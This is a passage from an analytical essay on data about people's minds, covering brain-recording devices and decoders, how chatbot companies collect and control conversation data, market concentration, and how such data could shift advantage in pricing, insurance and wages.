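Kunz and colleagues propose two protections. Attempted and silent speech differ in their overall level of neural activity, so researchers can train a decoder to ignore silent words. They can also make it start decoding only after the user silently says a keyword. Both protections change only the decoder, so anyone who keeps the raw recording could run a different decoder on it.

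### What headsets record

Most headsets use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltage on the scalp. The skull blurs the signal, and each electrode picks up the summed activity of large numbers of neurons, along with interference from the eyes and jaw. But EEG is cheap and needs no surgery.

Many companies sell neurotechnology to consumers. Centre for Future Generations' *Neurotech consumer market atlas* counted 271 companies that work only on neurotechnology and classed 153 of them (56%) as consumer firms. Nearly 64% of these rely on EEG, and none sells implants. The largest group, 52 firms, makes wellness and fitness products, for example to improve sleep or concentration. Another 32 make gaming and virtual-reality devices, and 27 sell software for analysing brain data. The survey leaves out general technology companies and counts firms rather than users, so it does not show how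 many people wear these devices or how much data they produce.

Most of these products estimate a state of mind rather than try to read words. Suppose the woman wore a headset while asking ChatGPT about her marriage. The log might show that ChatGPT suggested counselling and that she changed the subject. The headset might add that her attention increased when the suggestion appeared, or that she had stopped reading halfway through. This is more useful to a company that also has the conversation, because the text shows what she was reacting to. But a chatbot company can already see how long she paused and what she asked next, and a phone camera or a watch might provide further clues. The headset's value depends on how much it adds to these cheaper signals, and counting companies does not measure that.

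Conduit, a start-up, has tried to make up for the weak signal by collecting more data. In a late 2025 blog post, it reported about 10,000 hours of recordings from thousands of people, roughly 100 times the human recordings used for BIT. Participants wore headsets and sat in booths for about two hours at a time, talking or typing with a language model. Conduit's decoder takes the brain signals from the seconds before a person speaks or types and produces a sentence meant to match the idea, though not the wording. In one of Conduit's examples, a person was about to write that a room seemed colder, and the decoder produced a sentence about a breeze.

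According to Conduit, the decoder had never seen data from the people in its examples. If it worked that well in general, a company could learn something about what users were going to say before they said it, perhaps including what they decided not to say. A few selected examples cannot establish that it does. The post gave no error rate for a full set of sentences and no comparison with a decoder that received no brain data, which would also sometimes match the topic. Nor did the examples show how much of the signal came from the brain rather than from the jaw tension and eye movements that occur as people get ready to speak.

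### New people, unwilling people and the value of a large pool

A willing new user can train some decoders quickly. In Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people*, two people with implants typed by attempting finger movements after calibrating the system with as few as 30 sentences. One reached 22 words a minute with a word error rate of 1.6%.

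Brain recordings are much harder to decode when the person is unwilling. *Semantic Reconstruction of Continuous Language from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes decoders that recovered the gist of stories from brain scans of volunteers listening to them. Each decoder needed many hours of recordings from one person and did barely better than chance on anybody else. Volunteers could also spoil the result by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story.

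A large enough collection of other people's brain recordings might remove the need for those hours of cooperation. This is the hope behind brain foundation models, the neural counterpart of a general model of people. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes them as general-purpose AI systems trained on large and varied collections of brain recordings. During training, developers hide a short stretch of a recording and the model predicts it from what comes before and after. The recordings don't need labels, so developers can combine material from different people, devices and studies. They then adapt the model to a particular task with a few labelled examples.

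BIT includes a model of this type. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 367 hours of recordings from implants, 98 from humans and 269 from monkeys performing movement tasks. The benefit depended on how much data each participant had supplied for the task. On T12's attempted speech, with thousands of labelled sentences, BIT had an error rate of 6.35%, compared with 7.98% for an earlier two-stage decoder without this large-scale training. For silent speech, there were only 500 sentences from T12 and 712 from T15, and pretraining on the pooled recordings cut errors by 39% to 45% compared with training the same network from scratch. It also helped more than pretraining the network on the same person's attempted speech.

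Pooling data therefore matters most when a person has given little of their own, as is true of every new customer. Human recordings helped more than monkey recordings did, and Zhang and colleagues name their limited access to private human data as an obstacle. Both points suggest an advantage for whoever holds the largest human collection. The size of that advantage is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues did not test the decoder on someone whose data it had not seen. The 98 hours of human recordings included T12's and T15's own, and the decoder was also adapted to each of them with labelled sentences.

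A foundation model needs very little data from a new group of patients to make coarse judgements, such as whether someone has a disease. Hanley and colleagues cite BrainWave, a model that needed five examples to learn to detect early-stage Alzheimer's disease. A recording could therefore reveal a diagnosis that someone had never typed because they did not know it themselves. But detecting Alzheimer's is far simpler than writing out a sentence from a brain recording, so success at the first is weak evidence that a model can do the second.

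Developers train these models on data from public clinical and research archives and on private data from companies that make headsets and implants. Some of the archives are decades old. The people recorded agreed to a hospital test or a particular study, but developers now use the results for open-ended commercial purposes, often combining them with data from consumer devices. Hanley, Farahany and colleagues argue that people have a stronger claim to protection over such data than over text or images, because the data come from their bodies and because doctors and researchers have traditionally kept such data under strict rules. They raise questions of consent, privacy, bias and who should share in the benefits, and they suggest focusing on stewardship and collective governance of the data instead of ownership and copyright.

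Public archives also make it easier for newcomers to compete, since anyone who qualifies for access can train models on them. A company's own stream of headset recordings gives it data that rivals cannot download. Rules that closed the archives but left those private streams alone would protect patients but also strengthen the companies that already have the most data.

### How small the collections are

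All these collections are tiny compared with the logs of a large chatbot. Neuralink had 21 people with implants in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and most of what their implants record concerns moving a cursor or a hand. The two speech collections that Zhang and colleagues used as benchmarks together contain about 23,000 sentences, while the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella collected contain more than 50 times as many messages.

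Conduit's 10,000 hours are a large collection only by the standards of brain research. A chatbot with ten million daily users who each spent six minutes on it would generate a million hours of use every day, 100 times Conduit's whole collection, and the chatbot's operator could read the conversations without a decoder.

The difference could shrink if people started wearing sensors all day. The Centre for Future Generations reports that companies are building EEG into earbuds, headphones and glasses, and that investment in neurotechnology rose from €582 million in 2022 to €2 billion in 2024. Over the same period, new companies entered the field much more slowly, with only ten since 2023. The Centre suggests that investors may be backing fewer, larger firms, but also that some recent start-ups may not have announced themselves yet.

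## Who holds the data and why they collect in few hands

Brain recordings are so scarce that most data about minds comes from chatbots and social networks. Five American companies run most of the best-known chatbots outside China. At four of them, a total of eleven people hold most of the shareholder votes, or will once their company goes public. None of the five has a monopoly, and the leader's share of chatbot use fell sharply in the first half of 2026.

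### The largest holders

By late September 2026 OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, as Rijo reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The two figures are hard to compare because someone who opens an app once a month counts towards a monthly total but usually not a weekly one.

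Independent estimates apply one method to every app. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that in May 2026 ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Anthropic's Claude 245 million, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Google announced 900 million for Gemini that month. OpenAI's count may also be too high. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI acknowledges in its own study that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

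| Company | Users | Data about minds | Who controls the company | Several kinds of store under one person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT: 1.2 billion a week | Conversations, memories | A non-profit foundation appoints the board; Sam Altman is chief executive | Partly, through Merge Labs |
| Alphabet | Gemini: over 1 billion a month | Conversations, searches, video viewing, email | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes | Yes, but two people share control |
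| Meta | Meta AI: 1 billion a month (May 2025); social networks: over 3 billion a day | Conversations, posts, social ties, muscle signals | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | Yes |
| SpaceX | X and Grok: about 550 million a month, 117 million of them using Grok | Posts, conversations | Elon Musk, with about 82% of the votes | Yes, with Neuralink |
| Anthropic | Claude: about 245 million a month (estimate) | Conversations | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% of the votes; a trust elects most of the board | No |
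| Neuralink | 21 people with implants (January 2026) | Brain recordings | Privately held; Elon Musk is a co-founder | Yes, with SpaceX |
| Merge Labs | Research company | Brain recordings, if it succeeds | Privately held; Sam Altman is a co-founder | Partly, through OpenAI |

The voting shares for Alphabet and Meta come from their 2025 filings. The table leaves out Chinese companies, including ByteDance, whose video app TikTok reached a billion users in 2021.

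User numbers are a poor measure of how much each person reveals. In early 2026, when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI said people spent four times as much time in it as in the next largest AI app, and four times as much as in all other AI apps combined. Both statements can be true only if the next largest app accounted for nearly all the time spent in those other apps. Even so, OpenAI's lead in conversations is probably larger than its lead in users.

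### Who controls the companies

Musk has the firmest control over more than one kind of data store. His AI company xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that he would hold about 82.4% of the votes after its shares went on sale, enough to elect the whole board. Most of those votes come from a class of shares with ten votes each. Associated Press' *A look at the SpaceX IPO by the numbers* (2026) reports that he owns more than 90% of that class but only 12.3% of the ordinary class.

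The two mergers show how voting control can combine stores of data. X's posts and Grok's conversations began in separate companies and now belong to one, and Musk controlled both sides of each deal. Neuralink remains a separate company, and its recordings from 21 people would add little to what SpaceX holds.

Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes in Meta, which runs both a chatbot and the largest group of social networks. Since September 2025 the company has also sold a wristband that reads the electrical activity of muscles to let the wearer control a pair of glasses with small finger movements. These signals reveal much less about someone's thoughts than her messages do.

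Altman's formal position is weaker. Under the structure that OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a non-profit foundation appoints the board, which can dismiss him. An earlier board did so in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he returned within five days. His influence is therefore greater than a count of votes would suggest. OpenAI also invested in his brain-interface company, Merge Labs, in January 2026.

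Anthropic has split control between its seven co-founders and a trust. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the co-founders will jointly own a single share with 50.1% of the votes and no claim on profits. If most of them cannot agree how to use it, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The trust, whose trustees include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, elects a majority of the board. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic that carry almost no votes. Google therefore profits when Claude does well, so the two companies are less independent as rivals than they look.

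A controlling shareholder can choose the directors, who appoint the managers who decide how long to keep conversations and what to use them for. In most of these companies, outside shareholders cannot outvote him. This control does not automatically let him read anyone's messages. To look up one customer, he would need employees to break the company's rules and, in many places, the law.

### What the companies may do with conversations

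Companies use conversations mainly to train models, personalise the service through memory and choose advertisements. In 2025 Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University compared the privacy policies of six American chatbot developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Some let users opt out, but many people never change the default.

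ChatGPT's memory builds a profile of each user separately from training, which uses chats to develop the general model. The woman who asked ChatGPT about her marriage could therefore switch off training and still leave OpenAI with a detailed profile of her.

Advertising gives a company another reason to build such profiles. OpenAI announced in early 2026 that its advertising trial had reached more than $100 million in annualised revenue in under six weeks. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that just over 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay. The other nine in ten or so are a large potential audience for advertising.

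Meta went further in December 2025, when it began using conversations with Meta AI to choose which posts and advertisements people see on its social networks. Someone who chats about hiking may see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics and several other sensitive subjects this way, and it left out the European Union, Britain and South Korea at first. Google has been slower. Rijo notes that Alphabet's October results did not mention advertising in the Gemini app, although its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the plan for AI in Google Search as building the experience first, "followed by monetization". Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would carry no advertisements.

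### The data feedback loop

The usual explanation for concentration is the data feedback loop, which Maryam Farboodi and co-authors modelled in *Big Data and Firm Dynamics* (2019). Firms in the model collect data as a by-product of doing business and use them to make better decisions. Large firms do more business and so collect more data, which widens their lead. But in the model, a small firm that uses data well can still overtake a large one if someone will finance its losses while it grows.

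The faster the benefit of extra data shrinks, the sooner the loop weakens. A survey of *n* people has a typical error of at most 50/√*n* percentage points. A service with 100 users could estimate the share of people who prefer short answers to within about 5 points, and a rival with 400 users could do so to within 2.5, a difference that might show in the product. With 100 million and 400 million users, the errors are 0.005 and 0.0025 points, and nobody would notice the difference. The leader's advantage lasts longer for rare illnesses and unusual requests.

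The loop does not appear to be deciding the outcome in the chatbot market in 2026. The research firm Comscore tracked seven assistants in the United States and found that ChatGPT's share of prompts fell from 70% in January to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. A strong loop should have widened ChatGPT's lead. Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels or its margins of error, but a shift of 20 points is too large to dismiss easily. Gemini's rise is weak evidence that a newcomer can break in, because Google already had its search engine, Android phones and decades of records.

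Claude is a better test, because Anthropic had no older consumer business to draw on. The research firm Similarweb estimates that monthly users of Claude's mobile app rose from 9 million in August 2025 to 157 million a year later. Anthropic had investors willing to pay for its growth, as the model requires. Grok, by contrast, had exclusive data but had not become a leader. SpaceX told investors that its computing infrastructure, AI model and access to live data from X together create "a significant strategic advantage", though a company selling shares has reason to say so. In March 2026, only 117 million of the 550 million people using X and Grok each month used Grok's AI features.

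People may also credit data with advantages that come from something else. Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026) argue in *Personal Data as a Human Right* that data entrench large firms partly because these firms combine them with computing power and talent. A company that can afford the most chips and the best researchers gets more from the same conversation than a poorer rival would. If chips and researchers are scarcer than data, giving everyone the data would spread power less than we would expect from the feedback loop.

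### Hoarding and lock-in

Any number of companies can train a model on the same conversation, because using data doesn't use it up. Economists call such goods nonrival. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti show that society can gain a great deal when many firms use the same data, but that firms may hoard their data for fear that a rival will use it to take their customers.

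Suppose OpenAI's records would improve a small rival's medical advice by an amount worth 10 to the rival's customers. The rival could collect 3 of that as extra profit, and its customers would keep the other 7. OpenAI would lose 4 because some of its own users would leave. OpenAI will not sell for less than 4 and the rival cannot pay more than 3, so the sale does not happen. It would have left people better off by 6 overall, though that figure leaves out the privacy of the people in the records, who might have good reason to prefer that OpenAI keep them to itself.

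Hoarding stops data from spreading, but it does not determine who holds them in the first place. If five companies each keep their records to themselves, the data stay in five separate stores.

Lock-in discourages users from switching. An assistant with two years of accumulated memory can answer the woman's question about her tablets without asking which ones she takes. Suppose she looks a year ahead, and a rival's chatbot would be worth $2 a month more to her, a gain of $24. If she values the time and trouble of explaining her health, job and marriage all over again at $30, she stays. OpenAI could let its service fall up to $2.50 a month behind the rival's before she left. This gives OpenAI a little leverage over her, because she accepts a worse product than she would have chosen as a new customer.

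It is uncertain how much people lose by switching assistants. In the donated ChatGPT histories, a few dozen messages supplied most of what a model could infer about someone's basic traits, so a new assistant would soon infer them about as well. The woman could also ask ChatGPT to write out what it remembers and paste the answer into a rival assistant. But she could not easily move the record of particular events or anything the summary leaves out. As assistants begin to handle people's email, bookings and payments, they will hold more of this detail, and leaving will probably get harder.

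### How other people's data lower the price of one's own

The data externality makes it harder for people to protect their privacy by refusing to part with their data or by asking a high price for it. Daron Acemoglu and co-authors analyse this problem in *Too Much Data* (2022), where a platform buys data from people who resemble or know one another, so each sale reveals something about the rest.

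Suppose the woman values her privacy at 10, and other people's data already reveal 80% of what she would like to keep to herself. She has lost 8 before anyone asks for her own data, which the company now offers to buy for 2.

| | She refuses | She sells for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss through other people's data | −8 | −8 |
| Loss through her own data | 0 | −2 |
| Payment | 0 | +2 |
| Total | −8 | −8 |

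She is 8 worse off whether or not she sells, and any offer slightly above 2 would persuade her to sell. In general, if *v* is the value of her privacy and *s* is the share that others have revealed, the lowest price she will accept is (1 − *s*)*v*, and her loss at that price is *sv*. She values her privacy at 10 and would have kept all of it if everybody had refused, but an observer who saw her sell for 2 might wrongly conclude that she hardly cares about it.

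If a million people are in her position, the company pays 2 million for data whose loss costs them 10 million, so each person is 8 worse off. If the data are worth 5 per person to the company, it makes a profit of 3 on each, and society as a whole loses 5 per person. If the data are worth 12, society gains 2 per person, but the company gets 10 and each person still loses 8. The trade can therefore be efficient and still make the distribution much more unequal.

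Acemoglu and co-authors find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse. A second company might bid for the woman's data too, but it would pay only for what other people had not already revealed. The example suggests how the externality could favour the largest holder. If she minds each company's knowledge of her separately, a newcomer that knows nothing would have to offer her 10, whereas a company that already holds her friends' and neighbours' data could offer 2.

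The 80% figure is an assumption, and the true share depends on the kind of information. In the study of digital twins by Park and colleagues, always giving the most popular answer closed about 55% of the gap between random guessing and people's own consistency. Other people's data would reveal almost nothing about the woman's plan to leave her husband, unless she had told a friend who then asked a chatbot for advice. Externalities can also be benefits. For example, thousands of other patients' conversations could help ChatGPT give her better advice about her tablets.

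### Companies that record the brain

The consumer market for brain recordings has many small firms and few public commitments about data. In 2024 the NeuroRights Foundation, an advocacy group that Yuste co-founded, reviewed the privacy policies and terms of 30 companies. It found that 29 set no limit on the neural data they could collect, and only 14 gave customers the right to delete their data. In April 2025 three US senators cited the review when they asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to look into the industry. The review describes only what companies reserved the right to do in early 2024, and it covered a small part of an industry with 153 consumer firms, by the Centre for Future Generations' count.

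One argument in neuroethics, inspired by antitrust law, is that this market should stay fragmented. A company that builds a speech-decoding implant must decide, for example, whether the software should block hateful sentences. Citizens disagree about such questions, and in a democracy they ought to have the final say. Experience with social media suggests that a very large company can settle them alone, because its users have no alternative and its managers answer to few people. Medtronic and Boston Scientific are early leaders in the market for implants that stimulate the nervous system. On this view, governments should act before the market consolidates, because breaking up a dominant company is much harder.

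The argument relies on an analogy, not economic data, and doesn't claim that consolidation is inevitable. The 2024 review is also evidence against part of it. Most of the 30 companies were small, and being small had not made them careful with neural data. Splitting the market also makes it harder to improve decoders for people who have lost their speech, because they improve when researchers can pool recordings. Still, a small firm is easier to replace than a large one, and a bad decision by one of 153 companies affects fewer people.

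### Monopoly, a small group or neither

Several forces make it harder for one company to dominate. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have made tools for inferring personal traits cheap. Zaman and Garimella needed only Llama 3.3 to guess users' countries and genders from their chats. People can also run such a model on their own computers, so no company receives the conversation. Researchers have published some real chats, including WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. But if each of ChatGPT's weekly users started one conversation a week, the service would produce another million about every eight minutes. Public collections let newcomers build a general model of people, but they do not contain the profiles of a large company's customers.

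Users can also hold accounts with several providers. ChatGPT kept adding users while Claude and Gemini grew. Some people may have taken on a second assistant, although new users could also explain the growth. Competition has affected OpenAI. CTV News, citing several American outlets, reports that the company had expected to reach a billion users earlier in 2026 than it did. A second account reduces one company's power over a person, but it also gives another company a record of what she thinks.

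Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000. Based on Comscore's figures, the American chatbot market scored at least 5,200 in January 2026 and between about 3,500 and 3,800 in June, depending on how the five smaller assistants split the remainder. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated. By this measure, a small group of firms holds most of the market, though the leader lost share quickly between January and June.

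If ChatGPT gave bad advice or raised its prices, the woman could move to Gemini or Claude. Moving would help much less if she objected to a company keeping her conversations and training on them unless she opted out, because the largest providers have had similar terms. Competition between the companies also doesn't weaken the control that particular people have over each one. Musk and Zuckerberg would keep their majorities even if Grok and Meta AI lost half their users.

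## Advantage in prices, wages and contracts

A company that knows how much a customer would pay can charge her more, and one that knows what she tends to misjudge can sell her things she will regret buying. In economic models, such knowledge can move large sums from customers to the company's owners. Recent audits have found sellers quoting different people different prices for the same groceries and car rides, but have not shown that the sellers used knowledge of individual customers to set those prices.

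### How knowledge changes a price

Suppose one company sells an app that costs it nothing to supply. People's valuations, meaning the most they would pay, are spread evenly from 0 to 100. At a price of *p*, a share 1 − *p*/100 of people buy, so profit per person is *p*(1 − *p*/100). The most profitable single price is 50, at which half the people buy and profit is 25 per person. Buyers value the app at 75 on average, so they gain 25 on average, or 12.5 when averaged over everyone. The other half go without the app, even though supplying them would cost nothing.

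Now suppose the company learns only whether each person's valuation is above or below 50. It still charges the upper half 50, because a higher price would lose too many sales to raise profit. It charges the lower half 25, and half of them buy. Profit rises to 31.25, and customers keep 15.625. Nobody pays more than before, and people with valuations between 25 and 50 now buy the app.

More precise knowledge reverses the benefit. If the company can sort people into quarters by valuation, it charges the top quarter 75 instead of 50, and customers as a whole keep less than they did under a single price. If it knows each person's valuation, it charges them exactly that amount, and customers keep nothing.

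| What the seller knows | Prices | Profit per customer | Customers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall spread of valuations | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Which half each person is in | 25 and 50 | 31.25 | 15.625 |
| Which quarter each person is in | 12.5, 25, 50 and 75 | 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Each person's valuation | Each person's valuation | 50 | 0 |

With *k* groups of equal size, customers keep (50*k* − 37.5)/*k*² on average. This is 12.5 with three groups, the same as with one group, and 4.6 with ten.

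*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) identifies every way extra data can divide the gains between a monopolist and its customers. Customers are never worse off than if they had bought nothing, the seller never earns less than it would by charging a single price, and their combined gains never exceed the product's total value to all customers. Any division within those limits is possible. In the app example, the seller gets at least 25 and the combined gains are at most 50, so customers could keep anything from 0 to 25.

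Customers gain an average of 25 each only if somebody groups them in their own interest. For example, a group might contain equal numbers of people who value the app at exactly 25 and people whose valuations are spread evenly from 50 to 100. If the company charges 25, everyone buys and it earns 25 per person. If it charges 50, half of them buy and it still earns 25 per person, and any higher price earns less. The company therefore loses nothing by charging 25, and people who would have paid 50 pay half as much. But a company that held the data itself would separate the two kinds of customer and charge them different prices. The outcome depends on who decides what the seller learns, as well as on how much data there is.

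*A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (Kuwahara, 2026) identifies a mistake in the original paper's technical claim about replacing random prices with fixed ones, and proposes a new definition to fix it. For companies that sell several versions of a product, *Consumer-Optimal Segmentation* (2024) finds that grouping customers can still help them a good deal, but that when demand responds strongly enough to price, customers do best if the seller cannot tell them apart.

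### Mistakes and weak moments

Personalised pricing alone leaves a customer no worse off than if she had bought nothing, however well the seller knows what the product is worth to her. Manipulation can do more harm, because it gets her to pay more than the product is worth to her.

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that chooses which product to offer a user and at what price. Each product is either good or bad, and the user learns which by using it. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that their faults stay hidden for a while. One example is a mobile game with attractive graphics that lets new players succeed early and later makes money from in-game purchases. The platform can tell which products are glossy because it has data on how similar people used them. The user does not know which products are glossy or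 realise that the platform can tell.

The result depends on how long a bad product keeps its gloss. If the gloss wears off at a rate ρ per month, it lasts 1/ρ months on average. Suppose a good product is worth $100 a month to the user and a bad one is worth nothing. She thinks the product is equally likely to be good or bad, so she would pay $50 a month. If the gloss lasts one month, the platform earns little from a bad product before she drops it, so it does better to use its data to steer her towards good ones, which benefits her too. If the gloss lasts two years, the platform can collect about 24 payments of $50, or $1,200, for a worthless product. It can also raise the price over time, because each month without a problem makes her more confident that the product is good.

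In that second case, a glossy product is also safer for the platform than an ordinary one, which might turn out to be bad and show it next month. Acemoglu and colleagues find that users are then worse off than if the platform knew no more than they did. If the gloss lasts long enough, offering more products makes users even worse off, because the platform has more glossy ones to choose from.

The platform in Acemoglu and colleagues' model needs general knowledge of how people behave more than a detailed profile of each user, so a user gains little protection by keeping her own information private. Understanding what the platform knows would protect her much more. The paper shows that users who understood this could treat any surprising offer as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could then make no use of its extra information. Acemoglu and colleagues think most people don't understand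 what platforms can do. This is plausible, but they assume it rather than measure it.

A person's judgment varies from hour to hour. A woman who writes to ChatGPT late at night about leaving her husband might accept an expensive loan that she would refuse the next morning. Her messages could reveal much more about her mood at that moment than her purchase history would. This is perhaps the clearest advantage conversations could give a seller over older kinds of customer data, though it remains conjecture that any company has used conversations to time an offer to a customer's mood.

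### Insurers that know more than their clients

People usually know more about their own risks than an insurer does. Data about minds could reverse this, because the way a person types can point to Parkinson's disease before she or her doctor suspects it. Some economists call this reversal inverse selection.

Suppose an illness costs $10,000 to treat and everyone believes they have a 10% chance of getting it. Each person would pay $1,100 for cover, which is the expected cost of $1,000 plus $100 for peace of mind. An insurer that knew only the average risk would earn $100 per client. But another insurer can tell from its data which half of the people have a 5% chance and which half have a 15% chance. It sells cover at $1,100 to the low-risk half, who cost it an average of $500 each, and turns the rest away. It earns $600 per client from half as many clients, so its profit is three times as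 large. The low-risk clients overpay because they don't know how healthy they are, and the high-risk people have no cover.

If a rival had the same data, the two insurers would bid the price for low-risk clients down towards $500. High-risk people would gain little, because they would cost any insurer $1,500. A rival without the data could not safely compete. If it offered everyone cover for $1,050, the first insurer could win the low-risk half by charging them $1,040, leaving the rival with clients who each cost it $450 more than they paid.

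Such an advantage would be hard to detect from outside. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (August 2026) noted that insurance and credit prices necessarily depend on individual characteristics, because these determine risk. A client who receives an unusual quote therefore cannot easily tell whether it reflects her risk or takes advantage of her not knowing that risk.

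### What experiments and audits have found

In its *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (2025), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) describes tools that sellers can buy. Its staff examined documents from six suppliers, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. Together, the six had at least 250 clients, from grocers to online casinos. Some tools record how far a visitor scrolls, which product names she highlights with her mouse and how much of a video she watches. Others combine such signals with purchase records and data from brokers to build individual profiles.

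The study's hypothetical examples include a pharmacy that withholds a discount from regular customers because they would probably buy anyway, and a betting site that shows a pop-up when a hesitant visitor moves the cursor to close the page. The Record explains that the FTC used invented examples because it could not reveal the suppliers' trade secrets, and adds that the study does not make clear how extensively each supplier profiles people. Two Republican commissioners objected to the agency publishing before the investigation was complete.

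Several suppliers said their tools raised clients' revenue by 2% to 5%, and several said their tools raised profit margins by 1% to 4%. These are sellers' claims about their own products, and the staff did not measure any effect on consumers. Even if these claims are accurate, the gains are far smaller than the doubling of profit that perfect knowledge produces in the app example. In its 2026 statement, the FTC still described the extent of personalised pricing as "not well understood".

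Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra of the University of Chicago measured the effects of personalised pricing in a field experiment with an online recruitment company. They randomly varied the prices shown to new business customers, estimated how demand depended on the information customers gave at registration, and then tested personalised prices on other customers. The version they published in 2023 attributes a 55% rise in profit to a better single price for everyone, and only a further 19% to personalisation. But Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* summarises the finding as a 55% rise in profit, with lower prices for more than 60% of customers.

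More than 60% of customers in that experiment benefited from personalisation, but customers as a whole lost, because those who paid more lost more than the others gained. Simulations with the same data also showed that customers can gain or lose as a seller's data become more detailed, as in the app example. The customers were businesses and the data described their companies, so the experiment did not test what a seller could gain from knowing someone's mind.

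Two audits have looked for price differences from the customer's side. For Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), 437 volunteers added the same groceries to their baskets on the delivery app Instacart at the same time in September 2025. In the 193 usable submissions, about 74% of items had more than one price, and for those items the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. The price of a dozen eggs at one Safeway shop in Washington ranged from $3.99 to $4.79. Whole baskets differed by about 7%.

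The researchers tested whether age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart explained who paid more, and found no meaningful link. According to Fortune (2025), Instacart said it had assigned the prices at random, and it stopped supporting such tests in December 2025. The audit therefore showed that prices varied, but not that they were personalised. Its estimate of $1,200 a year for a family of four assumes that the family would keep getting the higher prices, which is unlikely if Instacart repeated the random assignment often.

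Random price tests are still relevant to personalised pricing because they show how strongly different kinds of customer react to a higher price. Dubé and Misra began their experiment with such a test. A company could test prices on shoppers who never notice, then use the results to set prices for people who took no part in the test.

In March and April 2026, Consumer Reports had 174 volunteers check fares on Uber and Lyft, the two largest American ride-hailing apps. On 30 routes tested remotely, the median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices was 42.4%. In Atlanta, 37 people looked up the same five-mile Lyft ride within the same minute and saw prices from $2.28 to $14.99. Consumer Reports did not control for the supply of drivers or small errors in the volunteers' locations. Both companies deny using personal data to set base fares.

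However, both do use personal data to choose who gets discounts, and a discount offered only to selected customers is a personalised price. If the list price is $15 and an algorithm sends a $5 coupon only to people who would otherwise refuse, they pay $10 and everyone else pays 50% more. Nearly half of the prices in the audit came with an advertised discount, and about 12% of these discounts appeared to be fake, because other riders could get about the same price without one.

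Neither audit involved a chatbot. There is also some reason to doubt that conversations would reveal precisely how much people value things, since a two-hour interview and survey answers did not improve the digital twins' predictions of what people did with money. Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) reports that New York City's council still moved to ban surveillance pricing in November.

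### Pay and monitoring at work

The arithmetic of the app example also applies in reverse to wages. Suppose every worker produces 100, and the minimum pay they would accept is spread evenly from 0 to 100. An employer that must offer everyone the same wage earns the most by offering 50. Half the workers accept, so it earns an average of 25 per worker across the whole pool, including those it doesn't hire. If it knew each person's minimum, it could pay exactly that, hire everyone and earn an average of 50 per worker. Data about minds could help the employer estimate those minimums by revealing, for example, that someone is afraid of missing next month's rent.

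Ride-hailing companies already use algorithms to set what passengers pay and what drivers receive. According to research by Len Sherman of Columbia Business School, cited by Consumer Reports, Uber raised fares and cut drivers' pay from about September 2022, and its share of fares grew from 32% in 2022 to 42% by the end of 2024. On a $20 ride, that increase moves $2 from the driver to the company. In Portland, Oregon, Consumer Reports compared receipts from riders and drivers and found that Uber and Lyft took between 43% and 49.5% of each fare.

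These figures show that owners gained at drivers' expense, but not that knowledge of individual drivers caused the gain. A company with only one large competitor can cut pay for all its drivers without knowing anything about them individually. To detect personalised pay, researchers would have to compare offers made to different drivers at the same time for the same trip.

Some employers also monitor workers' attention and fatigue. Cameras in lorries track drivers' eyes. SmartCap, an Australian product, puts EEG sensors in a headband worn inside a cap or helmet and warns wearers when they are getting drowsy. At the World Economic Forum's 2023 meeting in Davos, Farahany said that more than 5,000 companies were already monitoring employees' brain activity for fatigue. That count does not show how many employees wear the devices or what their managers do with the readings.

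A drowsiness warning that only the driver hears gives her power-to, because she can stop before she crashes. If the warning also goes into a file that managers use to assign shifts or dismiss people, it gives her employer power-over. False alarms then matter a great deal, because a file full of them could lose her the job, whereas a false alarm that only she hears leads at most to an unneeded break. Suppose drivers are drowsy 2% of the time, and a device catches 90% of those moments but also gives a false alarm in 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 checks, it gives 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so 73% of the alarms in a driver's file are wrong.

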